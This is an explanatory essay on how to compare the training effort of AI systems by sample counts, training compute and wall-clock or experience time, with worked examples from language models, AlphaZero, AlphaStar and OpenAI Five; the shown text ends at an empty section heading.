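# How to compare the training effort of AI systems: sample counts, wall-clock time and compute

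## What a training run uses up

Modern AI systems learn from data in a process called training. People can measure the effort that goes into training by counting the samples the system learns from, the hours or days the process takes, or the arithmetic operations the computers carry out. Published comparisons between systems usually use one of these measures, but the measures often give different results. A system may learn from very little data and still need a great deal of computing, and a run that finishes in an hour may involve as much arithmetic as one that takes all night.

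### How a model learns

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The parameters start with random values, so the predictions are worthless at first. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts text well.

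Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. In each step, the computer runs the model on a group of samples, called the batch, and scores the errors with a single number, the loss. It then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the loss, and shifts each one a little in that direction. For example, *NanoChat Speedrun Model* (2025), a page about one hobby-scale language model, includes a log that lists 561 million parameters and batches of 524,288 tokens. The run took 21,400 steps, so the model processed about 11.2 billion tokens.

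A sample is one unit of the data that a system learns from. For the nanochat model it is a token. For a system that sorts photographs it would be an image, and for one that plays a video game it might be a single step of the game. A sample count therefore means little unless the unit is stated. Our World in Data notes on its chart *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* that systems can be compared directly only within the same domain.

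The nanochat model learned from fixed data, meaning text that existed before training began and that the model could not add to. A developer who runs out of fixed text can train on it again, and each full pass over a dataset is called an epoch. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues in which up to four epochs were nearly as good as fresh text, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly.

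In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system produces its own data by acting in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a set of mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. It receives a reward, a number that reflects how well it did, and the training steps make the rewarded behaviour more likely. The next round of actions comes from the updated parameters, so the data change as the system improves. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the method as turning computing power into training data, because the developer runs many attempts and keeps the good ones for the system to learn from.

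In reinforcement learning, the time and money needed to act limit the supply of samples. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, points out that machines working in the real world are often fragile, slow or expensive, which makes every sample expensive to collect. Samples from simulation can be much cheaper. One setup that Dorner cites generated a billion frames of play, each a single image of the game, for about $25.

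### One run, three measures

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The run's sample count is then 20 billion tokens, or twenty per parameter. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives this ratio as the standard recommendation for developers limited by their computing budget.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the training takes. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Language models of the usual design need about 6 operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a research group's database of AI models, uses this rule where developers have not published a figure, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives the same approximation for models in which every parameter takes part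 in processing every token. For the invented run:

6 × 1 billion parameters × 20 billion tokens = 1.2e20 FLOP

The notation 1.2e20 means 1.2 times ten to the twentieth power, or 12 followed by nineteen zeros.

Wall-clock time is the time that passes between the start and the end of training, and it depends on the hardware. If a developer has 8 chips that each sustain 4e14 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), together they perform 3.2e15 FLOP/s. A training run of 1.2e20 operations then takes 1.2e20 / 3.2e15 = 37,500 seconds, or about 10.4 hours.

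With 80 chips instead of 8, each chip does a tenth of the work, and the run ideally takes about one hour. The model still processes 20 billion tokens, and the chips still perform 1.2e20 operations in total. The number of chip-hours (chips multiplied by the hours each one ran) also stays at about 83. In practice the run would take somewhat longer, because chips lose time passing results to one another. The extra chips make the run faster, but its speed doesn't measure how well the model learns.

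If the developer goes back to 8 chips and doubles the parameters to 2 billion, with the same text, each token requires twice as many operations, so compute doubles to 2.4e20 FLOP and the run takes almost 21 hours. The sample count is still 20 billion tokens.

| | Samples | Training compute | Wall-clock time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 8 chips | 20 billion tokens | 1.2e20 FLOP | 10.4 hours | 83 |
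| 1 billion parameters, 80 chips | 20 billion tokens | 1.2e20 FLOP | about 1 hour | 83 |
| 2 billion parameters, 8 chips | 20 billion tokens | 2.4e20 FLOP | 20.8 hours | 167 |

The nanochat log fits this arithmetic well. At six operations per parameter per token, 561 million parameters and 11.2 billion tokens come to 3.8e19 FLOP, and the log's more detailed count is 3.9e19. The main training took 394 minutes on 8 Nvidia A100 chips, so each chip sustained roughly 2e14 FLOP/s, about half the speed in the invented run. The whole job took 494 minutes because it also included tests and two shorter rounds of further training. A quoted training time is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with the period it covers.

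### Sample efficiency and compute efficiency

A training run that uses fewer resources is better only if it achieves as much, so researchers usually compare methods by fixing a level of performance and measuring what each method needs to reach it. Dorner defines an algorithm's sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples it needs to reach a chosen score on a given task. An algorithm that needs half as many samples is twice as sample-efficient.

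One could also fix the number of samples and compare the scores. Dorner prefers to fix the score and compare the number of samples, because scores are hard to interpret. Doubling a game score does not mean playing twice as well in any clear sense, whereas reaching the same score with half as many samples is easy to understand.

Compute efficiency is defined the same way, with operations in place of samples. The less training compute a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance, the more efficient it is. According to Dorner, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image recognition system from 2012, halved every 16 months over six years.

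A method can be more sample-efficient than another but less compute-efficient. Larger models generally need less data to reach a given loss, which the essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* offers as part of the explanation for why people learn from so little data. Suppose that in the invented run with twice the parameters, the 2-billion-parameter model matches the smaller model's final performance after 14 billion tokens. It is more sample-efficient, because the smaller model needed 20 billion tokens, but less compute-efficient, because it used 1.68e20 FLOP, 40% more than the smaller model. To be more efficient on both measures, it would have to match that performance in fewer than 10 billion tokens.

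In recent experiments, Kim and colleagues pushed this trade much further by fixing the supply at 200 million tokens of web text and putting no limit on compute. Repeating the text or enlarging the model soon made it fit its training text more closely but do worse on new text. They had more success with a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, and with training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well. Their estimate extrapolates fitted curves to infinitely many models of infinite size, so an actual run would gain less.

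*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain from runs carried out in full. The team trained a model of 1.8 billion parameters on just 100 million tokens for 960 epochs in total, saving many versions along the way and combining their predictions. The result matched what a reference method would achieve with about 12.9 times as much text. By the rule of 6 operations, 960 passes over the 100 million tokens take about 1e21 FLOP, more than eight times the compute of the invented run, for a two-hundredth of its text. A single model of the same size that read 1.29 billion fresh tokens once would use about 1.4e19 FLOP. Compared with that model, *q0* used about a thirteenth of the data and roughly 70 times the compute.

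Developers can sometimes save data without using more compute. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained a language model on about 160 million tokens of artificial patterns, generated by simple rules on a grid, before training it on ordinary text. The model then learned from text about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from scratch, which saved both real text and compute. The essay predicts that such improvements will become scarcer and that developers will increasingly have to use more compute to gain sample efficiency. That seems plausible, but the argument is based on a handful of methods.

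Whether the trade is worth making depends on which input is scarce. A robotics company that pays for every hour of a machine's movement may spend more on chips to need fewer hours. A developer with plenty of text but a limited budget for chips would instead use more text to spend less on chips.

### What forecasters need the measures for

People who forecast AI progress rely heavily on figures like these, and much of their work consists of extrapolating growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in a version from November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, as developers used more chips, better chips and longer runs. Extrapolating one input can miss a shortage of another. Kim and colleagues compared an earlier estimate of fourfold annual growth in compute with growth in web text of only 3% a year. Five years at those rates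 would multiply compute by about a thousand but add only some 16% to the text. A forecaster who looked only at compute would miss this slow growth in text, which could stall progress unless developers found other data or got more out of the text they had.

Forecasters also want to know how much progress comes from better methods and how much from larger inputs, since the two may not continue at the same pace. The answer depends heavily on the measure. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 Google chips for 168 hours, for about $43,000. A developer's note reproduced in Willison (2026) describes a run that beat GPT-2's score in 3.04 hours on 8 Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. Wall-clock time fell by a factor of 55, chip-hours by a factor of about 220 and cost by a factor of nearly 600. None of these ratios isolates the effect of better methods, because the newer chips also do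 more arithmetic per hour and per dollar.

Counting operations removes the effect of chip speed from the comparison. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses this method for the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on 8 H100 chips. Between 2024 and 2026, the record time and the estimated number of operations fell by nearly the same factor. Everything else, such as getting more work out of each chip, made training only about 1.1 times faster. The paper's estimate of the gain in compute efficiency, starting from GPT-2 in 2019, is around 1.6 times a year. This evidence is useful because the hardware and the target stayed the same throughout the contest. However, the operation counts are estimates that AI tools made from the contest records, and some of the record-setting techniques may not work on larger models.

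Sample efficiency matters most to forecasters where data are expensive. Dorner argues that success in games, where samples cost almost nothing, may not carry over to physical work unless systems learn from fewer samples or simulators improve. Dorner concludes that researchers who study the future of employment or the malicious use of AI need to know how fast the number of samples required is falling.

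Most comparisons between machines and people also use sample counts. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while a frontier model takes in tens to hundreds of trillions. Critics dispute whether the two counts measure the same thing.

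## Sample counts and what counts as one sample

A sample count depends on which unit of data is being counted. Many published figures come from Epoch AI's database of AI models. According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI usually takes the smallest unit that triggers an update of the model, and counts each distinct unit once. This unit is a token for text, an image for photographs, and a timestep for games. A timestep is a single moment at which the system can observe the game and act.

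The rule doesn't quite work literally, because developers update a model once per batch, not after each token or image. It is better to define a sample as the smallest unit that gets its own error score. A language model predicts every token of its training text, and each prediction adds to the loss, so each token is a sample. An image classifier makes one prediction per photograph, so a photograph is one sample, however many pixels it has.

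### Units for each kind of data

Epoch AI's working document *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* defines a unit for each task and works through examples, including most of those below.

| Task | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting photographs | image | ImageNet, a standard collection: 1.28 million images |
| Describing images | image with one caption | 82,783 images with five captions each: 413,915 pairs |
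| Generating text | word or token | GPT-3, a 2020 language model: 499 billion tokens, or 374 billion words |
| Translating | pair of sentences, or word | an English–French collection: 36 million pairs |
| Recognising speech | spoken word | 11,940 hours of English: about 163 million words |
| Playing games | timestep | an early Atari system: 10 million frames |

The choice of unit can change a count tenfold. For one translation system from 2014, the document records 36 million sentence pairs. Epoch AI's later table of models lists 350 million data points for the same system, which matches the 348 million words its developers reported. Neither figure is wrong, but comparing one system's sentence pairs with another's words would give a meaningless ratio.

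Converting between units also introduces errors. To convert hours of speech into words, the document assumes that English speakers read aloud at 228 words per minute, or 13,680 per hour. At that rate, 11,940 hours contain about 163 million words. The document's worked example gives 9.8 billion, which is sixty times too many, apparently because it converts minutes to hours twice. *Trends in training dataset sizes*, an analysis of the same database, assumes 150 words per minute, which would give about 107 million words.

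Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to measure, so choosing a unit is harder. Epoch AI's staff considered counting episodes, meaning whole games from start to finish, but some environments never end. They also considered measuring how much each moment of play could improve the system. That would be closer to what people want to know, but they could rarely calculate it from a published paper. They settled on timesteps because nearly every paper reports them and because producing data tends to take more resources as timesteps increase. They describe the choice as subjective.

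### Frames and decisions

Timesteps are ambiguous in Atari games, which researchers have used for more than a decade to test systems that learn by trial and error. The games run at 60 frames per second, and consecutive frames look almost the same, so researchers usually have the system choose an action once and the software repeat it for four frames. This is called action repeat, or frame skip. A paper's step count may then be the number of decisions or the number of frames, which is four times as large.

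*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced a popular test, now known as Atari 100k, in which a system may learn from only about 100,000 decisions in each game. The system in that paper made 102,400 decisions, and each chosen action was repeated for four frames, giving 409,600 frames. *UniZero* (2024) gives the limit as 100,000 steps, or 400,000 frames, but *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) describes it as 400,000 discrete actions. That description is defensible if every repetition of an action counts, though the system makes only 100,000 choices.

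The same paper compares this limit with the usual 200 million training steps when samples are not restricted. If both figures count frames, ordinary training uses 500 times as much play. Dividing 200 million frames by the limit of 100,000 decisions would instead give a ratio of 2,000, because the two numbers use different units.

A factor of four is common but not universal. *AtariBench* (2026), which tests models that take in both images and text, repeats each action for three frames, so 100,000 decisions there would be 300,000 frames. *UniZero* repeats actions twice in its simulated control tasks. The number of repeats also changes the task. In the Atari game *Assault*, a projectile can reach the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears. *AtariBench* allows ten decisions per second, so the player has time for about two decisions before being hit. Doubling the number of repeats would halve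 the number of decisions for the same amount of play, but it would leave the player time for only about one decision to dodge.

Frame stacking is a separate practice that also often involves four frames. Many systems take the last four frames together as one input, since a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Consecutive inputs therefore overlap. Epoch AI ignores stacking and counts each frame once, which is sensible because stacking adds no new gameplay.

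### Unique samples and processed samples

When a system trains on the same data more than once, there are two ways to count its samples. Unique samples are the distinct units in the data, while processed samples include every repetition. For a fixed dataset, the number of processed samples is the number of unique samples times the number of epochs. In the *q0* experiment, Mandal and colleagues trained on 100 million unique tokens for 960 epochs, so their models processed 96 billion tokens.

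Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* defines dataset size as the number of unique samples. Training compute depends on the total number of samples processed, including repeats, because a model performs the same arithmetic on a repeated token as on a new one. Epoch AI's compute formula therefore multiplies the number of samples by the number of epochs. The database has a separate field for epochs, but Epoch AI has filled it in for only 809 of 3,731 models. For the rest, readers can't tell from the dataset size alone how many samples were processed in training.

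A model can also process fewer samples than its dataset contains. GPT-3's dataset held 499 billion tokens. The model has 175 billion parameters, and Epoch AI lists its training compute as 3.1e23 FLOP. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that is enough compute for about 295 billion tokens, or about three-fifths of one pass through the dataset.

Systems that learn by trial and error often store recent play and train on random selections from it, a technique called replay. The amount of reuse varies widely, and some methods discard their samples after a single update. EfficientZero, an Atari system from 2021, collected 100,000 decisions and trained for 120,000 steps with 256 samples in each batch. It therefore processed about 31 million samples and used each decision roughly 300 times on average. Reuse reduces the amount of play needed but takes more compute, as a later section discusses.

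One training run can be counted in several ways. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned board games by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 44 million training games for chess. Training took 700,000 steps with 4,096 board positions in each batch, or about 2.9 billion processed positions, which is about 65 per game. If a typical game lasted 40 moves on each side, it produced about 80 positions, so AlphaZero used each one less than once on average. In a later run, described in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the memory held only the latest million positions, which new play continually replaced.

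Developers can also make more samples by altering existing ones, for example by rotating or shifting an image. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind system, turned each Go position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board, because the rules of Go are the same in every orientation. AlphaZero did not, since chess and shogi lack that symmetry. Epoch AI leaves such copies out of its counts because producing them takes almost no effort. A comparison of how many samples each system processed would still have to include them.

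### The same text under different tokenisers

A tokeniser is a program that cuts text into tokens, and different tokenisers cut the same text differently. One may keep "astoundingly" whole while another splits it into "astounding" and "ly". Suppose three developers each train a model on the same English novel of 75,000 words. The first uses a tokeniser that averages 0.75 words per token, a common rule of thumb for English, and counts 100,000 tokens. The second uses one with a larger vocabulary of tokens, which averages 0.9 words per token, and counts about 83,000. The third treats every letter and space as a token and counts about 450,000.

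If the first two models learn equally well from the novel, the second appears to need 17% fewer samples, but only because samples are counted in tokens. Both models were trained on the same text. If they are the same size, the second does use about 17% less compute, because a language model does its arithmetic token by token.

*Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* uses words as its preferred unit for this reason. Words avoid the problem in English, but Mandarin and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so someone has to decide where each word ends, and the document relies on dictionaries for this. It estimates about one word per token in Mandarin, Japanese and Korean, but describes most of its conversion rates as guesses intended to give the right order of magnitude.

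Epoch AI's current figures appear to mix the two units. Our World in Data's page about them refers to tokens in one place and words in another. The table of models lists 2 trillion data points for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 language model, but only 1.5 trillion for the 7-billion-parameter version. The compute figures for both versions imply about 2 trillion tokens, which is about 1.5 trillion words. A reader who took the table at face value would conclude that the larger model was trained on a third more text. Such a discrepancy hardly matters for trends that span many factors of ten, but it matters a great deal for a claim that one method is 30% more sample-efficient than another.

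### Imagined samples

Some systems learn from simulated play. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* describes one called SimPLe. It plays the real game, trains a model to predict what the game will do next, and then practises inside that model, using predicted frames instead of real ones. It then returns to the real game for another 6,400 decisions, and the cycle runs 15 times. SimPLe made about 100,000 decisions in the real game and about 15 million inside its model, so counting the simulated ones makes the total about 150 times larger.

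Imagined samples are not fully equivalent to real ones. If the learned model gets the game wrong, the player practises on situations that the real game wouldn't produce. Imagined samples also contain no new facts about the game, since the model learned only from real play, but they give the player many more chances to work out how to use the facts it contains. Researchers using Atari 100k usually count only real decisions.

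AlphaZero raises a similar issue. Its developers gave it the exact rules of chess, so it could play any number of simulated games against itself. Later systems such as EfficientZero learn how a game works from experience instead. Suppose such a system could learn the rules of chess from a small number of real games and then do the rest of its practice inside its own model. One could then argue that AlphaZero's roughly 40 million games were also simulated practice and shouldn't count against its sample efficiency.

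In a 2021 online debate, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies AI and the brain, considered a version of this argument in which AlphaZero needed just 100 outside games to learn the rules. Byrnes replied that the smaller figure would be interesting, but the 40 million games would still be an important fact about how AlphaZero and similar systems work. A system that needs 40 million games to become strong learns differently from one that needs a thousand, wherever the games take place.

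One good reason to count only real interaction is that it is often the scarce input. A robot's imagined falls cause no damage and use only computing time, which another measure already covers. Another reason is that once imagined play counts, it is hard to decide consistently where to stop counting. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations of how play might continue before each move in its training games. At 80 moves per game, its 44 million chess games would involve nearly 3 trillion simulations. Someone who counts the games because they are practice would need a reason to leave out the simulations.

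AlphaZero trained on the positions from its games and used simulations to choose moves and set the training targets. This distinction between training data and simulations depends on the system's design, and another design could make it less clear.

Others in the debate objected that people may also rehearse without noticing, for example in dreams or when an answer suddenly comes to mind. Nobody can count those rehearsals, so a count that includes imagined games for machines but omits them for people would be lopsided. Byrnes doubts that much rehearsal happens unconsciously. He also argues that someone replaying a memory pays little attention to the outside world, so rehearsal in people mostly replaces new experience instead of adding to it.

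Byrnes accepts that real samples are the right count for an engineer with plenty of compute and little data, but he objects to using that count alone to compare how machines and people learn. His objection seems right, and the hardware behind AlphaZero supports it. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate self-play games and 64 second-generation chips to train the network, so a description that left out those games would omit what most of the chips were used for. The clearest practice is to report the numbers of real and imagined samples separately.

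### Inherited experience

A system may begin training with knowledge that other people or systems used samples to acquire. This knowledge can come from human demonstrations, a pretrained model or a teacher model. A sample count that covers only the final round of training omits those earlier samples.

Human demonstrations are recordings of people doing the task. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, first learned to imitate about 18 years' worth of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. The human games were little more than a thousandth of the total, but they gave the system competent play to start from. Dreamer 4, an agent from 2025 that learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft*, practised entirely inside a learned model of the game. Its count of real interactions during training is therefore zero, but it depended on about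 2,500 hours of play that contractors had recorded.

Pretraining is an earlier round of training on other data, which produces a base model for later rounds. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies it to Atari. The system first learns from existing recordings of play, which may be of any quality, and then gets the standard 100,000 steps in the game. Because it has already trained on recordings of the game, comparing its score directly with that of a system that started from random parameters would be misleading. The comparison still makes sense for a developer who already owns the recordings and wants to know how much new play is necessary.

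A language model's latest round of training can use far fewer samples than the model has learned from in total. If a developer takes a base model trained on 2 trillion tokens and trains it further on 10 million tokens of medical text, the second round uses 10 million samples, but the finished model has learned from 200,000 times as many. In Epoch AI's database, the figure for training compute includes the compute used to pretrain the base model, but the figure for training time excludes the hours spent training a previously published base model. Dividing one figure by the other would therefore give a misleading speed for such a model.

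In distillation, a trained model, called the teacher, produces outputs that are used to train another model, called the student. The student's sample count includes the teacher's outputs but not the text the teacher learned from. A student may therefore reach a given level of performance with far fewer samples than a model that learns from ordinary text. This is a real saving for someone who already has access to the teacher, but it is weak evidence that the student's learning method is more efficient.

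There is no natural point at which to stop tracing what a system inherited. AlphaZero learned from no human games, but it started with the rules of each game and an input layout that matched the board. It also reused settings that researchers had tuned for AlphaGo Zero, and neither system's sample count includes the tuning runs. A practical approach is to count the samples in the final round, then list each thing the system inherited, with its size if recorded.

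### Difficulty, variety, redundancy and quality

Even with an agreed unit and a full account of inheritance, a count gives every sample the same weight. *Trends in training dataset sizes* points out that a 16-by-16-pixel image and a detailed 4K image each count as one data point. Counting bytes instead would give large images too much weight, because neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical and add little information. Compressing the files first would not solve this, because the count would then depend on the compression program. Measuring information content directly would be better in principle, but researchers mostly cannot calculate it.

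A sample count gives every sample equal weight, even if a system learns more from some than from others. Five captions of the same photograph count as five samples, though they may all mention the same dog. AlphaZero's first games, played almost at random, count as much as its last ones, when it was stronger than any human. In a pole-balancing game, a system may learn less from an attempt that fails at once than from a long one. Counting timesteps partly corrects for this, since longer attempts contain more of them, but a system can still learn more from one attempt than from another of the same length.

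An experiment with synthetic data by Lee and colleagues (2026) illustrates how large these differences can be. They first trained some models on about 160 million tokens of artificial grid patterns and others on ordinary web text, then put all of them through normal language training. The patterns worked better even when the web text was ten times larger, at 1.6 billion tokens.

The team had also filtered the patterns by compressing each one with a standard program. They dropped those that shrank to almost nothing, which were trivial, and those that barely shrank, which were close to noise. The remaining patterns had hidden rules that a model could work out from context. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the parts of the model that relate each token to earlier ones. This suggests that the models learned a general skill of finding rules, since the patterns contained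 no words or facts. The tenfold advantage applies only to this preparatory stage, and the models still needed ordinary text to learn language.

Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether generated text could substitute for a larger collection of real documents. They paired related documents in a fixed collection, trained a model to write one from the other, and added new documents generated by that model to the training text. Their language models had 3 billion and 6 billion parameters and processed up to 1 trillion tokens. For the same number of processed tokens, the method worked better than repeating the original text. It achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much unique text.

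The generated documents would raise a count of unique samples, since they can all be different. But the model that wrote them had learned from the original collection, in which a separate pretrained model had found the related pairs. Much of the language models' improvement came from training on the same ideas in a new form.

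## Two kinds of time: simulated experience and days on the clock

A system's training time can be measured as experience time or wall-clock time, and the two can differ greatly. Experience time is how long the play would last at normal human speed, summed over all parallel copies. Wall-clock time is how long the training actually took. AlphaStar's self-play was equivalent to about 13,300 years of *StarCraft II* but took 44 days. Experience time is another way to express the sample count, since longer play contains more steps, while wall-clock time also depends on the hardware.

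### Converting steps into years of play

The conversion takes one multiplication:

experience time = number of steps × seconds per step at normal speed, summed over all parallel copies

If 1,000 copies of a game each run for an hour at normal speed, the system gains 1,000 hours of experience in one hour. A single copy running 1,000 times faster than normal would produce the same amount. The formula can therefore also be written in terms of the hardware:

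experience time = wall-clock time × number of copies × speed relative to normal

At 60 frames per second, a standard Atari training run of 200 million frames lasts 200,000,000 / 60 = 3.33 million seconds, which is 926 hours or 38.6 days. Dorner gives "38.6 hours" for this, which is 24 times too short, but correctly converts 90 billion frames into 47.6 years in the same sentence. Comparing ratios is a quick way to check published figures like these. Since 90 billion is 450 times 200 million, the durations should also differ by a factor of 450, but 450 times 38.6 hours is only about two years.

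Repeated actions are another common source of error. In the Atari 100k test, the system makes 100,000 decisions and each action is repeated for four frames, which gives 400,000 frames, or about 1.85 hours of play at 60 frames per second. Dividing the number of decisions by 60 would give only 28 minutes.

The formula works only for tasks that have a normal speed. Text has none, because people read at different rates. At 150 words per minute, the 20 billion tokens of the invented run in the first section would take about 190 years to read aloud, but a faster reading speed would give a smaller figure for the same training. Chess has the same problem. If each player had five minutes for a whole game, AlphaZero's 44 million training games would take up to about 840 years. At one minute per move and 80 moves per game, they would take 6,700 years. For chess and text, it is clearer to report the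 number of games or tokens.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a system that plays the five-against-five video game *Dota 2*, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. OpenAI (2019) reported that the system had trained on about 45,000 years of self-play over ten months, an average of 250 years per day.

At 250 years of experience per day, 45,000 years takes 180 days, but the run lasted 296 days, from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the system trained for only 180 of those days. The team lost the rest to restarts and to returning to earlier versions. Over the whole period, the system gained an average of about 152 years of experience per day.

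The system gained experience by running many games at once. Each game ran at about half its normal speed, because the machines could then handle slightly more than twice as many games in parallel. A typical 45-minute match would have taken about an hour and a half. At 250 years per day, the system gained experience about 91,000 times faster than it would have from a single game at normal speed. By the second formula, about 180,000 games must have been running at any moment.

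The total also depends on whether each match or each player is counted. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reported that an earlier stage of the project played 180 years of games per day, or 900 years counting each of the five players on a team separately. OpenAI's later figure of 250 years per day seems to count each match once. Counting the five players separately would raise the total from 45,000 years to 225,000, and counting both teams would double that, since versions of the system played both sides.

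Counting each match once seems better here. According to Berner and colleagues, teammates share what they can see of the map, so the five copies on a team receive almost identical information. Adding up their hours would exaggerate how much of the game the system had seen. The number of players would still be useful to report, because each makes its own decisions.

Experience time also leaves out how much computing each hour of play requires. In August 2018, an earlier version of OpenAI Five lost to professional teams after about 10,000 years of play in a month and a half. By April 2019, experience had grown by a factor of 4.5 and calendar time by a factor of almost 7, but OpenAI reported that training compute had grown by a factor of 8. The team had changed the model's size in between, and a larger model needs more arithmetic for each step of play, which probably explains at least part of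 the difference.

The form of the input also affects how much computing a given amount of simulated experience requires. OpenAI Five received its 45,000 years of experience as lists of numbers describing the game, such as the position and health of each character, instead of images of the screen. Berner and colleagues explain that drawing every frame would have multiplied the project's computing needs many times over.

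The ten months also included much of the system's development. OpenAI's engineers kept changing the model and adding parts of the game, and the game's publisher released new versions. The engineers transferred the trained parameters to a new setup more than twenty times so that they didn't have to start training again. After the championship, they trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final setup. Rerun used about a fifth of the resources and won over 98% of its games against the original.

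Rerun took two months, according to the paper, although the start and end dates printed there are only 25 days apart. If two months is correct, it is a better estimate of how long the final method takes to learn the game than the team's ten months, which were spent partly on finding the right setup. The ten-month figure is still the better estimate of how long the whole project took.

### AlphaStar: 200 years or 13,300

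Published figures for AlphaStar's experience differ even more. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of the system, gives up to 200 years of play for each agent. An agent here is one separately trained player. The total of 13,300 years comes from a 2026 calculation for the later version that reached Grandmaster level, the top league of human players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, don't give a total, but they describe the setup in enough detail to work one out:

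12 learners × 25,000 new steps per second × 0.369 seconds per step × 44 days

The system had 12 learners, each updating the parameters of one agent, so 12 agents trained at the same time. Each learner processed about 50,000 steps per second, but the system used each piece of data twice, so only about 25,000 of those steps were new. Observations were on average 0.369 seconds of game time apart. The 12 learners therefore gained about 110,700 seconds of game time per second of real time. Over 44 days, or 3.8 million seconds, that is 4.2e11 seconds of game time, which is about 13,300 years.

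The result is approximate. If all 50,000 steps per second had been new, the total would be about 26,700 years. The average wait may also have changed as the agents learned, since they chose when to look at the game next. However, the estimate is consistent with the number of matches Vinyals and colleagues ran at once, which was 16,000 for each learner. If each match supplied data from one player, the matches would have to run at a little over half their normal speed to produce 25,000 steps per second together. That is plausible, since OpenAI's *Dota 2* games ran at a similar rate.

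DeepMind's figure of 200 years covers a single agent from the preliminary version, which trained for 14 days on 16 chips. In the later version, each agent trained for 44 days on 32 chips. Scaling the first figure up for the longer run and the extra chips gives 200 × (44/14) × 2, or about 1,260 years per agent. This is close to the figure of about 1,110 years per agent that comes from dividing 13,300 years by 12. Most of the difference between 200 and 13,300 years therefore comes from counting 12 agents instead of one, and the rest from a longer run on more hardware.

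The right figure depends on whether the question is how much a single agent played or how much play the method needed. Only three of the 12 agents were meant to be the finished players, one for each of the game's three races. The other nine were practice opponents that looked for weaknesses in those three or in the whole group. In a smaller test, adding the practice opponents raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Some of the main agents' strength came from play that isn't counted in their own totals, so the full 13,300 years better measures how much play the method needed.

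AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games of about ten minutes each, which add up to 18.5 years of game time. Each game has two players, so the recordings contain about 37 years of individual play.

The next table compares experience time with wall-clock time for these systems. It also includes DQN, an early DeepMind system for Atari, which took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames.

| System | Experience time | Training time | Hours of play per hour of training |
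|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, one Atari game | 38.6 days | 9.5 days | 4 |
| AlphaStar, January 2019, one agent | up to 200 years | 14 days | up to 5,200 |
| AlphaStar, final version, one agent | about 1,110 years | 44 days | 9,200 |
| AlphaStar, final version, all 12 agents | about 13,300 years | 44 days | 110,700 |
| OpenAI Five | about 45,000 years | 180 days | 91,000 |

OpenAI Five had over three times as much experience as all of AlphaStar's agents combined, but this doesn't show that AlphaStar's method learns faster. The games are different, AlphaStar began by imitating people, and OpenAI Five learned only 17 of Dota 2's 117 characters.

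### What an hour of play contains

An hour of play contains a different number of decisions in each game. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames per second, so it made 27,000 decisions per hour. AlphaStar made just under 10,000. An Atari system that repeats each action for four frames makes 54,000. A year of experience in one game may therefore contain several times as many samples as a year in another.

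Even within one game, an hour of play can give a machine and a person different experience. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines the version of AlphaStar that beat the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in December 2018. That version could see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a human player sees only one screenful at a time and must use actions to move the view.

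In their second game, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa 270, but many of MaNa's fastest actions merely switched back and forth between groups of units early in the game. AlphaStar was fastest during battles, when speed matters most, and in each of its wins against MaNa it reached nearly 500 actions per minute or more over five seconds of fighting. Korzekwa found typical combat peaks of 200 to 350 in matches between human professionals, and concludes that the difference in speed was large enough to influence the result substantially.

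The final version of AlphaStar had to move its view around the map, as a human player does, and DeepMind limited it to 22 different actions in any five seconds. An hour of its play is therefore more comparable to an hour of human play than an hour of the earlier version's play is. For either version, hours measure only how long the games lasted, so a comparison with people also has to consider what the player could see and do.

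### AlphaZero's four hours

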